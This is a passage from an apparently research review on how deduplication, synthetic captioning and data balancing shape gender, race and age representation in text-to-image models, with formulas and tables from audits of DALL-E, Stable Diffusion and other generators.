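The rule measures similarity instead of counting people, so it might favour younger faces. The 110 descriptions include eight kinds of baby. In a cluster of surgeons, which has no babies, a description of a baby could easily keep the lowest average similarity, and the program would go on choosing the surgeon images most similar to that description. This is one possible reason for the uneven age results, but nobody has tested it. The method also uses CLIP both to find the duplicates and to match the people in them to descriptions, so it inherits CLIP's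 biases at both points.

Clustering further limits FairDeDup. The program handles each cluster separately, partly for speed and partly to stop it from making up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses. But if CLIP has put male and female dancers into separate clusters, no set of duplicates contains both, so the program never chooses between them. This does no harm if the two clusters are about the same size and have the same rate of duplication. If the women's cluster has more duplicates, it loses more images, and FairDeDup can't correct the difference.

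The same limit applies to any set that shows only one group. In the example with the doctors, each merged pair consists of two images of Black doctors. FairDeDup could choose either image but would still keep only 100 of the 200. Keeping the rest would require a stricter threshold or an embedding that distinguishes the people.

### The missing test on image generators

Slyman's models all match images with text rather than generating images. Recognising a female surgeon in a photograph is a different task from drawing one when the prompt is "a surgeon", so a wider gap in recognition doesn't establish a shift in generated images. The effect on a generator could be larger or smaller. A generator tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data, so counting a stock photograph once instead of 300 times should directly affect its output.

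No published study appears to have compared the people in pictures from text-to-image models trained with and without deduplication. OpenAI had such a pair of models for DALL·E 2 in 2022, but reported only raters' preferences and the number of copies. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 also trained models on data with and without near-copies, but reported only memorisation.

A new test would have to account for how developers now rebalance their data after removing duplicates. *Z-Image* balances its data using the groups of similar images found during deduplication, and *WeLM-Image* fills a quota for each concept. A quota can restore the number of images of doctors after deduplication, but it can only draw on the images that are left.

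## What do synthetic captions add, omit or invent about people?

Recaptioning changes the text paired with each image, and this can alter who appears for a prompt as much as filtering and deduplication, which change the set of training images. If half of the pictures of female doctors are captioned "female doctor" while all the other pictures of doctors are captioned "doctor", the model sees only half of the women with the plain caption, much as if a filter had removed the rest.

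### Why developers replaced alt text

Betker, Goh and colleagues made the best-known case for synthetic captions in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 paper behind DALL-E 3. They argue that text-to-image models ignored parts of users' prompts because they were trained on poor captions. People who write alt text usually name the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number of objects, their colours or any writing in the picture. Often the text is about something else. One photograph of a bathtub had the caption "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and one of a quilt under an iron had "is he finished...just about!"

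Fairness is another argument for new captions. Many of the LAION-400M captions containing "Latina" or "Desi" also contained sexual terms, and a program that describes only what is in the picture would remove many of those associations. But alt text can also record things that nobody can see in a photograph, including names, nationalities, religions and some occupations, and a new caption usually omits them.

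### How OpenAI trained its captioner

A captioner is a language model that receives an image as well as text. During training it learns to predict each word $t_j$ of a caption from the words before it and from the image $i$, by maximising

$$\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\,F(i)\big)$$

where $F(i)$ is the image's CLIP embedding. The captioner can therefore inherit CLIP's biases, as many of the filters do.

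OpenAI first trained the captioner on pairs of images and text, and it tended to leave out details, as captioners usually do. The developers then trained it further on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject, to produce "short synthetic captions". They repeated the process with long descriptions that also cover the background, style and colours. The paper doesn't say who wrote these two small sets, or how the writers handled gender, age or race. Any habit in either set could spread to the captions for every image in the full dataset.

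To test the new captions, Betker and colleagues trained three identical image generators on the same images. One used only the original captions, one used short synthetic captions 95% of the time, and one used long synthetic captions 95% of the time. They generated 50,000 pictures with each and measured the CLIP similarity between picture and caption. Both models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the one trained only on original captions when tested on original captions, and much better when tested on long synthetic ones. In a second test, with 65%, 80%, 90% or 95% long captions, the score rose with each increase in that share, and DALL-E 3 uses 95%.

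CLIP is poorly suited to scoring long captions. It processes only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and Aubin and colleagues found that its scores for long captions correlate poorly with human judgement. Human raters preferred DALL-E 3 to its competitors, but that model had many improvements besides synthetic captions, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the captions contributed.

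OpenAI kept the original human-written text for 5% of its training captions because image generators learn accidental patterns in the captions. If every caption ends with a full stop, a prompt without one may work badly. OpenAI's paper warns that a captioner may have habits that are hard to detect and that become biases of the image model. Its examples are punctuation, capital letters and length, but writing "woman" for some people and "person" for others would be the same kind of habit, and 5% human text would do little to offset it.

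DALL-E 3 shares some of its captioner's faults. Both are unreliable about whether one object is to the left of another or underneath it. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 is unreliable when a user asks for a particular species. Betker's team blames the captions in both cases, but didn't test this by training a second model with corrected captions. Still, the match is close enough to make it plausible that captioning errors about people carry over in the same way.

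### Caption mixes after DALL-E 3

Stable Diffusion 3 used far more of the original text. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, its developers chose an even mix of original and synthetic captions because synthetic captions might make the generator forget concepts that the captioner never learned. A model trained on the mix scored 49.78% on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match short prompts, compared with 43.27% for a model trained on original captions alone. Most of the gain came from placing objects, counting them and giving each of several objects the right colour, while the score for the colour of a single object fell slightly. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also reports better prompt-following with an even mix than with original captions alone.

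Several newer pipelines use no web text. For *GPIC* (2026), Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues collected 100 million training images and gave each one a machine-written caption: 45% short, 45% medium, 9% long and 1% lists of tags. For *i1* (2026), Zeng, Luo and colleagues used only long captions. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale recaptioning in Chinese and English, but its account of the training data gives no proportions.

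The method in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) falls between these approaches. The developers keep a web caption as one option if its image-text matching score is above 0.65. If the score is between 0.30 and 0.65, a captioner writes a new caption from the picture and the old text. This can save a word such as "midwife" that nobody could infer from the picture. But the score comes from a CLIP-type model, so a truthful caption about something the picture doesn't show can still score too low.

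Another safeguard is to have a model check the captions. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) annotates its images with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and uses the largest to remove captions that don't fit the image. This should catch a caption about the wrong object, but is less likely to catch a habit that all three models share, such as calling any hospital worker in a tunic a nurse.

Models trained only on long captions handle short prompts badly. Zeng and colleagues found that one such model scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts, against 0.47 for a model trained on short captions. When a language model first expanded the prompts into paragraphs, the long-caption model scored 0.73, the best result in the comparison. Their final system therefore rewrites every prompt. When a user types "a doctor", the image depends on how the rewritten prompt describes the doctor as well as on the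 image generator.

### How captions change what a word means

A captioner can state a trait more often for one group than for another. Let $p(g)$ be group $g$'s share of the images for some concept, and $m(g)$ the share of that group's captions that name the trait. Among the remaining plain captions, the group's share is

$$p_{\text{plain}}(g)=\frac{p(g)\,\big(1-m(g)\big)}{\sum_h p(h)\,\big(1-m(h)\big)}$$

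This is the keep-rate formula with $1-m(g)$ in place of $k(g)$. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors are women, and the captioner writes "female doctor" for 30 of them but "male doctor" for only 6 of the 60 men. The captions that don't mention gender then cover 10 women and 54 men, so women are 16% of the pictures whose captions most resemble the prompt "a doctor". Seshadri's team found that human caption writers also mention gender far more often for female mechanics than for male ones.

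The same may be true of disability. A captioner that describes only visible things can write "blind" when the picture shows a white cane, but has no basis for it otherwise. OpenAI reports that DALL-E 3 has learned strong associations between blindness or deafness and particular objects. Captions are one possible cause, though web pictures that illustrate disability with the same few objects would have a similar effect.

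When synthetic captions leave out a word for an identity, the word becomes rarer in training but keeps the associations it had in the original captions. Suppose a captioner never writes "Latina" and the developer mixes 95% synthetic captions with 5% original ones. The word then appears a twentieth as often, and only in original captions. If 28% of those captions contained sexual terms before, as Birhane's team counted in LAION-400M, 28% still do. The women in the pictures benefit, because most of the time their caption is now something like "a woman in a red dress". But someone who types "Latina" still gets whatever the web attached to the word, unless the NSFW filter has removed those images. Using the word accurately in new captions would dilute the association.

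The setting can also lead a captioner to guess. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma et al., 2025) gives the example of a skateboarder whose gender isn't clear from the photograph. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, called the skateboarder "a young man". If 30 of 100 skateboarders with hidden faces are women and the captioner writes "man" for all 100, a text-to-image model trained on those captions will associate "man" more closely with skateboards. It will also have 30 fewer examples of "a woman on a skateboard" to learn from.

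Longer captions give a captioner more chances to add details that fit a stereotype. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a person had written that a girl was sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. A machine-written version placed her in a "cozy kitchen" and described a man on a couch in the background, whose presence supposedly suggested a family setting. The researchers mark the man as an error. If a captioner adds "cozy" or "caring" more often to pictures of women, a generator trained on those captions will learn to draw women for those words.

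### One photograph, three captions

Suppose a very small dataset contains the photograph of the midwife in the Kenyan clinic and nine other pictures with the caption "health worker", three of which show women.

| Caption for the photograph | Words it illustrates | Effect on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text: "Grace, outreach visit, March" | a first name, a month, "outreach" | women stay at 3 of 9 for "health worker" |
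| Neutral: "A health worker holds a newborn in a small clinic" | "health worker", "newborn", "clinic" | women rise to 4 of 10 for "health worker" |
| Gendered: "A female health worker holds a newborn in a small clinic" | the same words, and "female" | women stay at 3 of 9 for "health worker", but "female health worker" gains an example |

The alt text teaches the model almost nothing useful about health workers. The neutral caption makes women more common among them, and the gendered one makes it easier to request a woman. (In a real network, each would also have some of the other's effect.)

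A captioner might instead write "A woman in a blue uniform holds a newborn baby". This is accurate but omits her job, so the picture becomes one more example of a woman with a baby. If the captioner calls her "a young mother", it replaces her job with a guess. None of these versions contains "midwife" or "Kenya", so training on the photograph does little to help the model respond to prompts that use either word.

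### Do richer captions contain more gender bias?

Hirota and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether detailed captions are more biased. They started with the training images of COCO, also known as MSCOCO, which has short captions written by people. They then produced three richer sets of captions for the same images:

- ShareGPT4V builds on long descriptions from GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model.
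- FuseCap runs several vision models, such as an object detector, and has ChatGPT combine their findings with the original caption.
- CapsFusion has ChatGPT merge the original caption with one from BLIP, an older captioner.

Gender error measures the share of captions that call a woman a man or the reverse, and object recall measures the share of an image's objects that its caption mentions. The researchers also counted how many captions mention at least one object that isn't in the image.

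The stereotype score, which they call LIC, depends on a classifier that tries to guess the pictured person's gender from the caption. As the measure's creators defined it in 2022, the explicit gender words are hidden first, so the classifier has to use other clues. In essence, the score is

$$100\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{human}})$$

where $a_{\text{new}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the new captions and $a_{\text{human}}$ that of one trained on the human captions.

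Recall disparity measures whether captions mention the same objects for men and women. If captions mention 70% of the handbags in pictures of men and 40% of those in pictures of women, the gap for handbags is 30 points. The published figure averages these gaps over COCO's 80 kinds of object, regardless of whether the rate is higher for men or women.

The researchers then trained BLIP further on each set of captions and had the four resulting models describe new images. In the table, "retrained" refers to these models' captions.

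| Captions | Length (tokens) | Object recall (%) | Gender error (%) | Stereotype score | Recall disparity | Captions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Retrained on human captions | 10.9 | 45.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
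| Retrained on CapsFusion | 15.3 | 48.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Retrained on FuseCap | 42.0 | 56.9 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| Retrained on ShareGPT4V | 153.8 | 56.3 | 3.4 | 14.3 | 30.5 | 21.5 |

Hirota's team concludes that more descriptive captions contain more gender bias and more invented details. They report that models trained on these captions usually make both problems worse, increasing gender bias by 30.9% on average.

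### How much of the difference is bias?

The human captions necessarily score zero for stereotypes, because the formula compares them with themselves. Their zeros for gender error and invented objects look built in too. A stereotype score of zero therefore means "the same as the human captions", which may themselves contain stereotypes.

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) show in *Balancing the Picture* that human captions contain clues to gender even without gendered words. They replaced such words in COCO captions, so that "a man sleeping with his cat" became "a person sleeping with their cat". A classifier trained on the edited captions still separated pictures of men from pictures of women with a score of 78.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Men were over-represented in groups of captions about sport, and women in groups about kitchens.

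Longer captions contain more such clues. A description that mentions a man's tie and beard makes his gender easy to guess without stereotyping him. ShareGPT4V's captions are about 15 times as long as the human ones, but length can't fully explain their score, because FuseCap's captions are a quarter as long as ShareGPT4V's and score almost as high. The stereotype score doesn't separate accurate details from invented ones, which would be a more useful distinction.

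The researchers also report an almost perfect correlation between object recall and the stereotype score ($R^2=0.99$), but it rests on only four data points. Human captions and CapsFusion are low on both measures, and FuseCap and ShareGPT4V are high on both. A straight line can always fit two tight clusters well, so the correlation is little evidence of how the measures relate between those extremes.

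CapsFusion's captions stay close to the human captions on every measure of bias, but they mention only slightly more objects. These results may not hold for web data, because CapsFusion had careful human captions to start from, whereas web captions are often more like "Grace, outreach visit, March".

Recall disparity is the most convincing result because human captions have a measured score of 7.0, rather than an automatic zero, and ShareGPT4V's score is much higher, at 24.9. FuseCap mentions nearly as many objects as ShareGPT4V, but its disparity is only 9.9, so detailed captions don't have to be this uneven.

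ShareGPT4V's captions mention handbags more often for pictures of men than for pictures of women, perhaps because the captioner, like human writers, tends to mention what is unexpected. The omissions may affect an image generator more than the mentions do. If many pictures of women contain a handbag that the caption leaves out, the model learns to associate handbags with the word "woman" and may draw them without being asked, whereas it would give a man a handbag only if the prompt requested one.

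The evidence that retraining amplifies bias is mixed. ShareGPT4V's stereotype score fell from 17.4 to 14.3 after retraining, while FuseCap's rose from 14.3 to 17.3. The model retrained on human captions also got worse on all three measures of gender bias, so some of the increase comes from BLIP or from retraining. The human-caption model's gender error was 3.1%, close to the 3.4% of the model retrained on ShareGPT4V, but its stereotype score was lower, at 5.5 compared with 14.3.

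These retrained models write captions, so they can't show what the same captions would do to an image generator. If captions mention handbags that aren't in the pictures, a captioner trained on them learns to invent handbags, but an image generator might instead become less reliable at drawing them.

### Errors in newer captioners

Recent captioners usually misgender clearly visible men and women at similar rates. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six vision-language models on 2,130 COCO photographs of one person each, half of them men and half women. They also showed the models pictures of workers with another person, such as a doctor with a patient, and checked whether "his" or "her" was the more likely next word for the worker. The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative number means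 a higher error rate for women.

| Model | Gap in captions (points) | Gap in choosing "his" or "her" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.19 | 3.64 |

The gaps in captions are tiny. For Qwen3-VL, the gap of 0.19 points amounts to two photographs. This is encouraging because Chandrasegaran's team and Zeng's team both wrote their captions with other sizes of Qwen3-VL. The gaps were also below two points on a second, much smaller set of photographs.

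The captioning test is lenient, however. It counts a caption without any gendered word as correct, so a model that wrote "man" for every man and "person" for every woman would make no errors. The captions without a gendered word would then all describe women, as in the doctor example. The test also uses only photographs of people whose gender is clear, which excludes cases like the skateboarder. The pronoun test forces the model to choose a gendered pronoun, and MiniCPM's error rate on it was 45 points higher for women than for men.

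Xiang and colleagues also found that examples in the instructions can shift a model's bias. In a similar pronoun test with only the worker in the picture, MiniCPM's error rate was initially 27.5 points higher for women than for men, but with eight examples in the instructions that all showed women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The effect on captions was smaller but usually in the same direction. Standard scores for caption quality hardly changed, so a developer who chooses instructions by those scores could shift the gender bias without noticing. Replacing the photographs in the examples with AI-generated images, but keeping the captions, reduced the bias in most of the models.

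There is much less evidence on race. Hirota and colleagues studied only gender because captions mention it more often than other traits. They cite earlier work that also found racial bias in captioning models, though weaker than gender bias, and leave the effect of richer captions on racial bias to future research.

### Neutral captions and control

Developers could tell the captioner not to guess. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran and colleagues publish their full instructions, which require the captioner to "Use ONLY what is clearly visible" and to write in neutral, literal language. The instructions contain no specific rule about gender, race or age, so whether a caption mentions them depends on the model's default behaviour. Published samples include "a person" blowing a flame and "five female volleyball players". The team chose its captioner by scoring summaries, counting, positions, attributes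 such as colour, and text reading, but did not specifically score how captions describe people's identities.

Replacing every "man" and "woman" with "person" would be simple and would make $m(g)$ zero for everyone. In the earlier example, women would make up 40% of the pictures captioned "doctor", the same as their share of the images. But the dataset would no longer teach the model what "a female doctor" looks like. DALL-E 3's trouble with plant species suggests that users can't reliably ask for something if the captions don't name it reliably. Neutral captions also leave the images' other biases in place. If most of the doctors are men, the model will still learn that doctors are usually men.

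Lin and colleagues try to neutralise only the unclear cases. They take 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that are alike except for the person's gender and compare the captioner's internal representations of each pair. The main differences give a set of directions $U$ that encode gender. For a new image with representation $h$, the method removes that part:

$$h' = (I-UU^{\top})\,h$$

The method replaces a gendered word with a neutral one only if the gender signal in $h$ is below a threshold. A skateboarder in one photograph became "a person", while a woman on the phone in another remained "a woman". A higher threshold prevents more guesses about gender but also removes more correct descriptions.

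The method could leave some guesses about gender in place because it treats a strong gender signal as a sign that the person's gender is visible. A captioner that strongly associates skateboarding with men could produce such a signal from the skateboard alone. The researchers found weaker signals on average for images where gender was unclear, but the signals for clear and unclear images overlapped.

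The formula for plain captions suggests a simpler remedy, because the group shares stay the same whenever $m(g)$ is equal for all groups. A developer could write two captions for each image, one that names visible traits and one that doesn't, and choose between them at random. Women would still be 40% of the doctors in images with plain captions, and the other captions would teach the model to follow prompts such as "a female doctor". Developers who already store several captions per image could do this with little extra work, although they would still have to decide which traits a captioner may name from appearance.

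Even accurate identity words can change how a model depicts people they don't describe. OpenAI describes a prompt for a concert where a woman plays the violin beside "an Asian man" with a guitar. The prompt didn't mention the woman's race, but she tended to look Asian too. When "African" replaced "Asian", the word had no such effect on her. Captions that describe each person in a picture separately might reduce this effect, but nobody has shown that they do.

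### The missing comparison

At least five teams have trained image generators on the same images with different captions. Three did so for DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and *Efficient Scaling*. Zeng's team compared five captioners, and Aubin's team compared four captioners and a mix of them. All five teams measured image quality or how well pictures matched their prompts. No known published study compares the people in these models' pictures.

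The choice of captioner could easily matter. In Aubin and colleagues' test, the generator trained on ShareGPT4V captions had the best FID, the measure of distance from real images, at 5.2 against 7.3 to 8.0 for the others. ShareGPT4V also had the highest stereotype score and recall disparity of the original caption sets in Hirota's study. A developer who looked only at FID would choose it. (Aubin's team preferred a mix because ShareGPT4V alone did worse on other kinds of prompt.)

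DALL-E 3's default skew towards young white women doesn't show how synthetic captions affect what a model learns about people, because OpenAI changed the sexual-content filters as well as the captions and has published no version trained on the same images with their original text.

The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 training experiments in a little over 700,000 processor-hours, or roughly 2,300 processor-hours each, and found that cutting one dataset from 13.7 million images to 0.4 million did little harm. Researchers could take pictures of people at work from LAION-400M, for which Girrbach's team has published person-level captions and labels, and train one model on each of four versions: the alt text, a captioner's usual output, neutral captions, and captions that name gender for a random half of each group. They could then measure how often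 each model produces a woman for "a doctor" and for "a female doctor". If the formula is roughly right, the last two models should produce similar shares of women for "a doctor", and the model trained with gender named in half the captions should follow "a female doctor" more reliably.

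## Are newer, more heavily curated models less biased?

Audits that apply the same method to several generations of models show no steady decrease in bias. A newer model may generate more images of women than its predecessor but also more of White people, or associate women more closely with particular jobs. Developers change more than the training data between releases, so these audits can't isolate the effect of filtering.

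### The first comparison

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 using prompts such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician" for 146 occupations. The first version of the paper covers more than 96,000 images.

To avoid assigning a gender or race to people who don't exist, the researchers generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that combined 17 ethnicity terms with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person". Software sorted these into 24 clusters by appearance, and the researchers checked which cluster each occupation picture most resembled. The table gives the share of occupation pictures matched to clusters where "woman" or "Black" was one of the most common terms in the reference prompts.

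| Occupations | US workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL-E 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Middle fifth for women | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| Fifth with the fewest Black workers | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Fifth with the most Black workers | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

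DALL-E 2 was the least diverse, although OpenAI had filtered its data, removed duplicates and reweighted the rest to restore the original proportions. Only 1.3% of the occupation pictures fell into a cluster that came mainly from "non-binary" prompts. A portrait can't show whether someone is non-binary, so this cluster reflects how the models draw the term.

Stable Diffusion 2 produced fewer images of women than version 1.4 in every group of occupations. One would expect this from its strict sexual-content filter, but Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers.

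Luccioni's team also tested 11 popular models that other developers had built by further training Stable Diffusion models. The diversity of the models' images varied, sometimes differently for gender and ethnicity.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) is the longest comparison within one model family. Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations with each of four models, using five neutral prompts such as "a headshot of a nurse". They labelled all 8,000 pictures with the face-analysis tool DeepFace.

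| | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 77.0 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| White people (%) | 56.7 | 57.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Average distance from an even gender split (points) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |

Version 3 Medium drew the most women, but its occupations were, on average, about as far from an even gender split as version 1.5's because of where the additional women appeared. The study's figures imply that, between those two versions, women rose from about 40% to 55% of the pictures for ten historically female occupations but stayed at 5% or 6% for ten historically male ones. Pilots were 98% male in version 3 Medium, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier models.

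Representation improved, but the association between gender and occupation grew stronger. The gap between the two groups of occupations grew from about 34 to 50 points. This is further from equality but closer to the gap of about 61 points in the US workforce, so whether it counts as progress depends on which of the two is the reference.

DeepFace may also have distorted the ranking. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that it recognised only 51.1% of the women in one set of pictures from version 2.1, against 76.5% for version 3.5 Medium. If similar rates applied here, the true share of women would be about 44% for version 2.1 and 39% for version 3 Medium, which would reverse their order. The error is probably much smaller, because one of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. But 50 pictures spread over four models are too few to show whether DeepFace misses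 more women in some models' pictures than others.

Gupta and Brown also generated 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five of the occupations. Men made up about 70% of them, against roughly 84% for the Stable Diffusion models, but the sample is small, so this is weak evidence. For these five occupations, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more men than version 1.5, so the choice of occupations can also reverse a ranking.

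In a much larger study, *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and concluded that general-purpose models were becoming less biased. But their prompts asked for 100 random objects, and they counted unrequested additions, such as a tree behind an apple, as bias. A model could therefore score as less biased without changing whom it draws as a surgeon.

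### Skin tone, age and disability

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL on 93 stigmatised identities, including disabilities, illnesses, sexualities and being transgender. They generated 50 pictures for each prompt, such as "a full color, front-facing photo of a person who is transgender", and measured skin colour directly.

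Version XL's skin tones were 13.5% darker on average than the older models' and about 30% less varied. The researchers interpret this as a stronger link between stigma and darker skin, with less variety among the people shown, though someone who checked only the average might see an improvement, since earlier versions often defaulted to light skin. Gupta and Brown's figures fit the researchers' interpretation, because version XL produced more images of White people than version 1.5 when the prompts named occupations. But the two studies measure different things, and the averages for all 93 identities can't show how pictures of transgender or gay people changed.

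The racial makeup of the people in generated pictures can also depend heavily on the subject. Across the ten Stable Diffusion models that Schneider and Hagendorff tested, 12% of the people generated were Black, but in violent scenes the share was about 25%. They name Stable Diffusion 3 as an exception, with a share of 0.42% for gang violence. That figure may be a misprint, because it amounts to less than one picture in 200 and the category probably had fewer than 200 pictures.

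Closed models from early 2026 also have strong defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 pictures with each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women, against 29.4% of GPT's. It labelled about 96% of both models' people as White, and none of Gemini's as Black. The average age was 26.5 for Gemini's people and 31.7 for GPT's.

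Pooling the two models would give 61.5% women, which doesn't represent either model. Prompt wording also mattered, since GPT drew women for 0.8% of the "human being" prompts and 72.5% of the "someone" prompts.

In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), 82% of the people in DALL-E's images looked younger than 30, compared with 29% in FLUX's. Few people looked over 50 in either model's images: 2% for DALL-E and 6% for FLUX.

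The evidence on disability is harder to reduce to a ranking. For *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 100 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. In both models, pictures of "a person with a disability" looked more like a person with a mobility impairment than a blind or deaf person, and this tendency was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL. Software rated the emotional tone of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures about mental disorders as more negative than DALL-E 3's, but people rated DALL-E 3's as more negative. DALL-E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which may have conveyed more emotion and more stereotypes.

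### The same model can give different results

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It made the change to the system around the model, not to the trained model itself. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

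OpenAI published the twelvefold increase without the percentages behind it. The rate could have risen from 2% to 24%, or from 8% to 96%, but it can't have started above 8.3%. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't describe the technique, though many people suspected that it added words to users' prompts. An auditor who tested DALL-E 2 in June and again in August could easily have credited the improvement to better training data.

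The change also complicates the 2023 audit, in which DALL-E 2 came last even though OpenAI had already made the change. Luccioni and colleagues used the model through OpenAI's API, so they couldn't control for hidden changes to their prompts or be certain that they were testing the same model on different days.

Prompt rewriting is easier to see in DALL-E 3, which returns the revised prompt. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that these revisions often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. A demographic count of the people in the images therefore partly measures how the language model rewrote the prompt.

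In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), rewriting 14 prompts about jobs raised the share of people of colour in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures from 25.4% to around 55% with three of the four language models tested. The original prompts produced four pictures each, with no women for eight jobs and no men for four. The overall gender split of 61% to 39% hid most of this segregation.

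Hidden instructions can affect bias even when nobody rewrites the prompt. Many recent generators use a language model as the text encoder and give it a standing instruction, called a system prompt, about how to interpret the user's words. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older kinds of text encoder, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They ran 1,024 prompts ten times each and measured how far gender, age, ethnicity and appearance departed from an even distribution. The generators with language models followed prompts better but were more skewed, and Qwen-Image was the most skewed.

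These generators also differ in data, size and training, so the comparison doesn't prove that language models cause the skew. A second test isolated part of the mechanism by removing the system prompt, which weakened the link between neutral job titles and gender in the prompt's embedding, before the generator drew anything. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) adjusted the embedding while Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated pictures for six occupations. This reduced their score for gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 without changing the model's weights.

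Audit results can also depend on which product is tested. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tests fast, cheap versions of three models, and its results may not hold for slower versions from the same families. Hammad and Sowah noticed that Meta's Emu used information about the user when it generated images through WhatsApp, so two auditors might get images of different people from the same prompt.

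### What deliberate balancing achieves

Instead of comparing finished products, researchers can balance the data themselves and train a model on it. The largest such study is of CLIP. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each. Their algorithm evened out the numbers of perceived men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. For a group $s$ and an occupation $y$, the association they wanted to remove is

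$$\big|\,P(y\mid s)-P(y\mid \text{not } s)\,\big|$$

If 6% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 1% of everyone else are, the association is 5 points.

The researchers measured representation by checking whether a model favoured "man" or "woman" for ordinary pictures that mostly gave no reason for either. They measured association by comparing how strongly it linked occupations to pictures of men and of women. Balancing the training data reduced both biases. Representation depended most on the most recent data. Switching to balanced data for the last 10% of training had a large effect, and so did switching away from it. Association changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

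This may matter for corrections made late in an image generator's training. Stability AI used its looser sexual-content filter for only about 8% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's training steps. If generators learn as CLIP does, such a late change could restore the number of women more easily than the range of things women are shown doing, but nobody has tested this.

Alabdulmohsin's team also tried to remove indirect clues. A model might still connect pilots with men because a cockpit looks like machinery, and other pictures connect machinery with men. Removing the correlation between gender and a list of such clues reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once. Balancing also improved image classification while making it harder to match images with captions, though better data and a better architecture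 seemed to offset that cost. (FairDeDup, which balances groups while removing duplicates, had similarly mixed effects on CLIP.)

Tests on image generators are much smaller. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026), a generator trained on a gender-balanced set of celebrity faces produced 55% women and 45% men. Repeating images of men in the training data until the groups were equal gave the same result. Balancing brought the generated images close to an even split, but this model takes no prompts, so the test can't show whether the prompt "nurse" still produces women.

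Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, trained a small diffusion model from scratch on balanced pictures for "nurse", "philosopher" and "person", but used prompt embeddings that placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The model generated roughly equal numbers of men and women for "person", but mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "philosopher".

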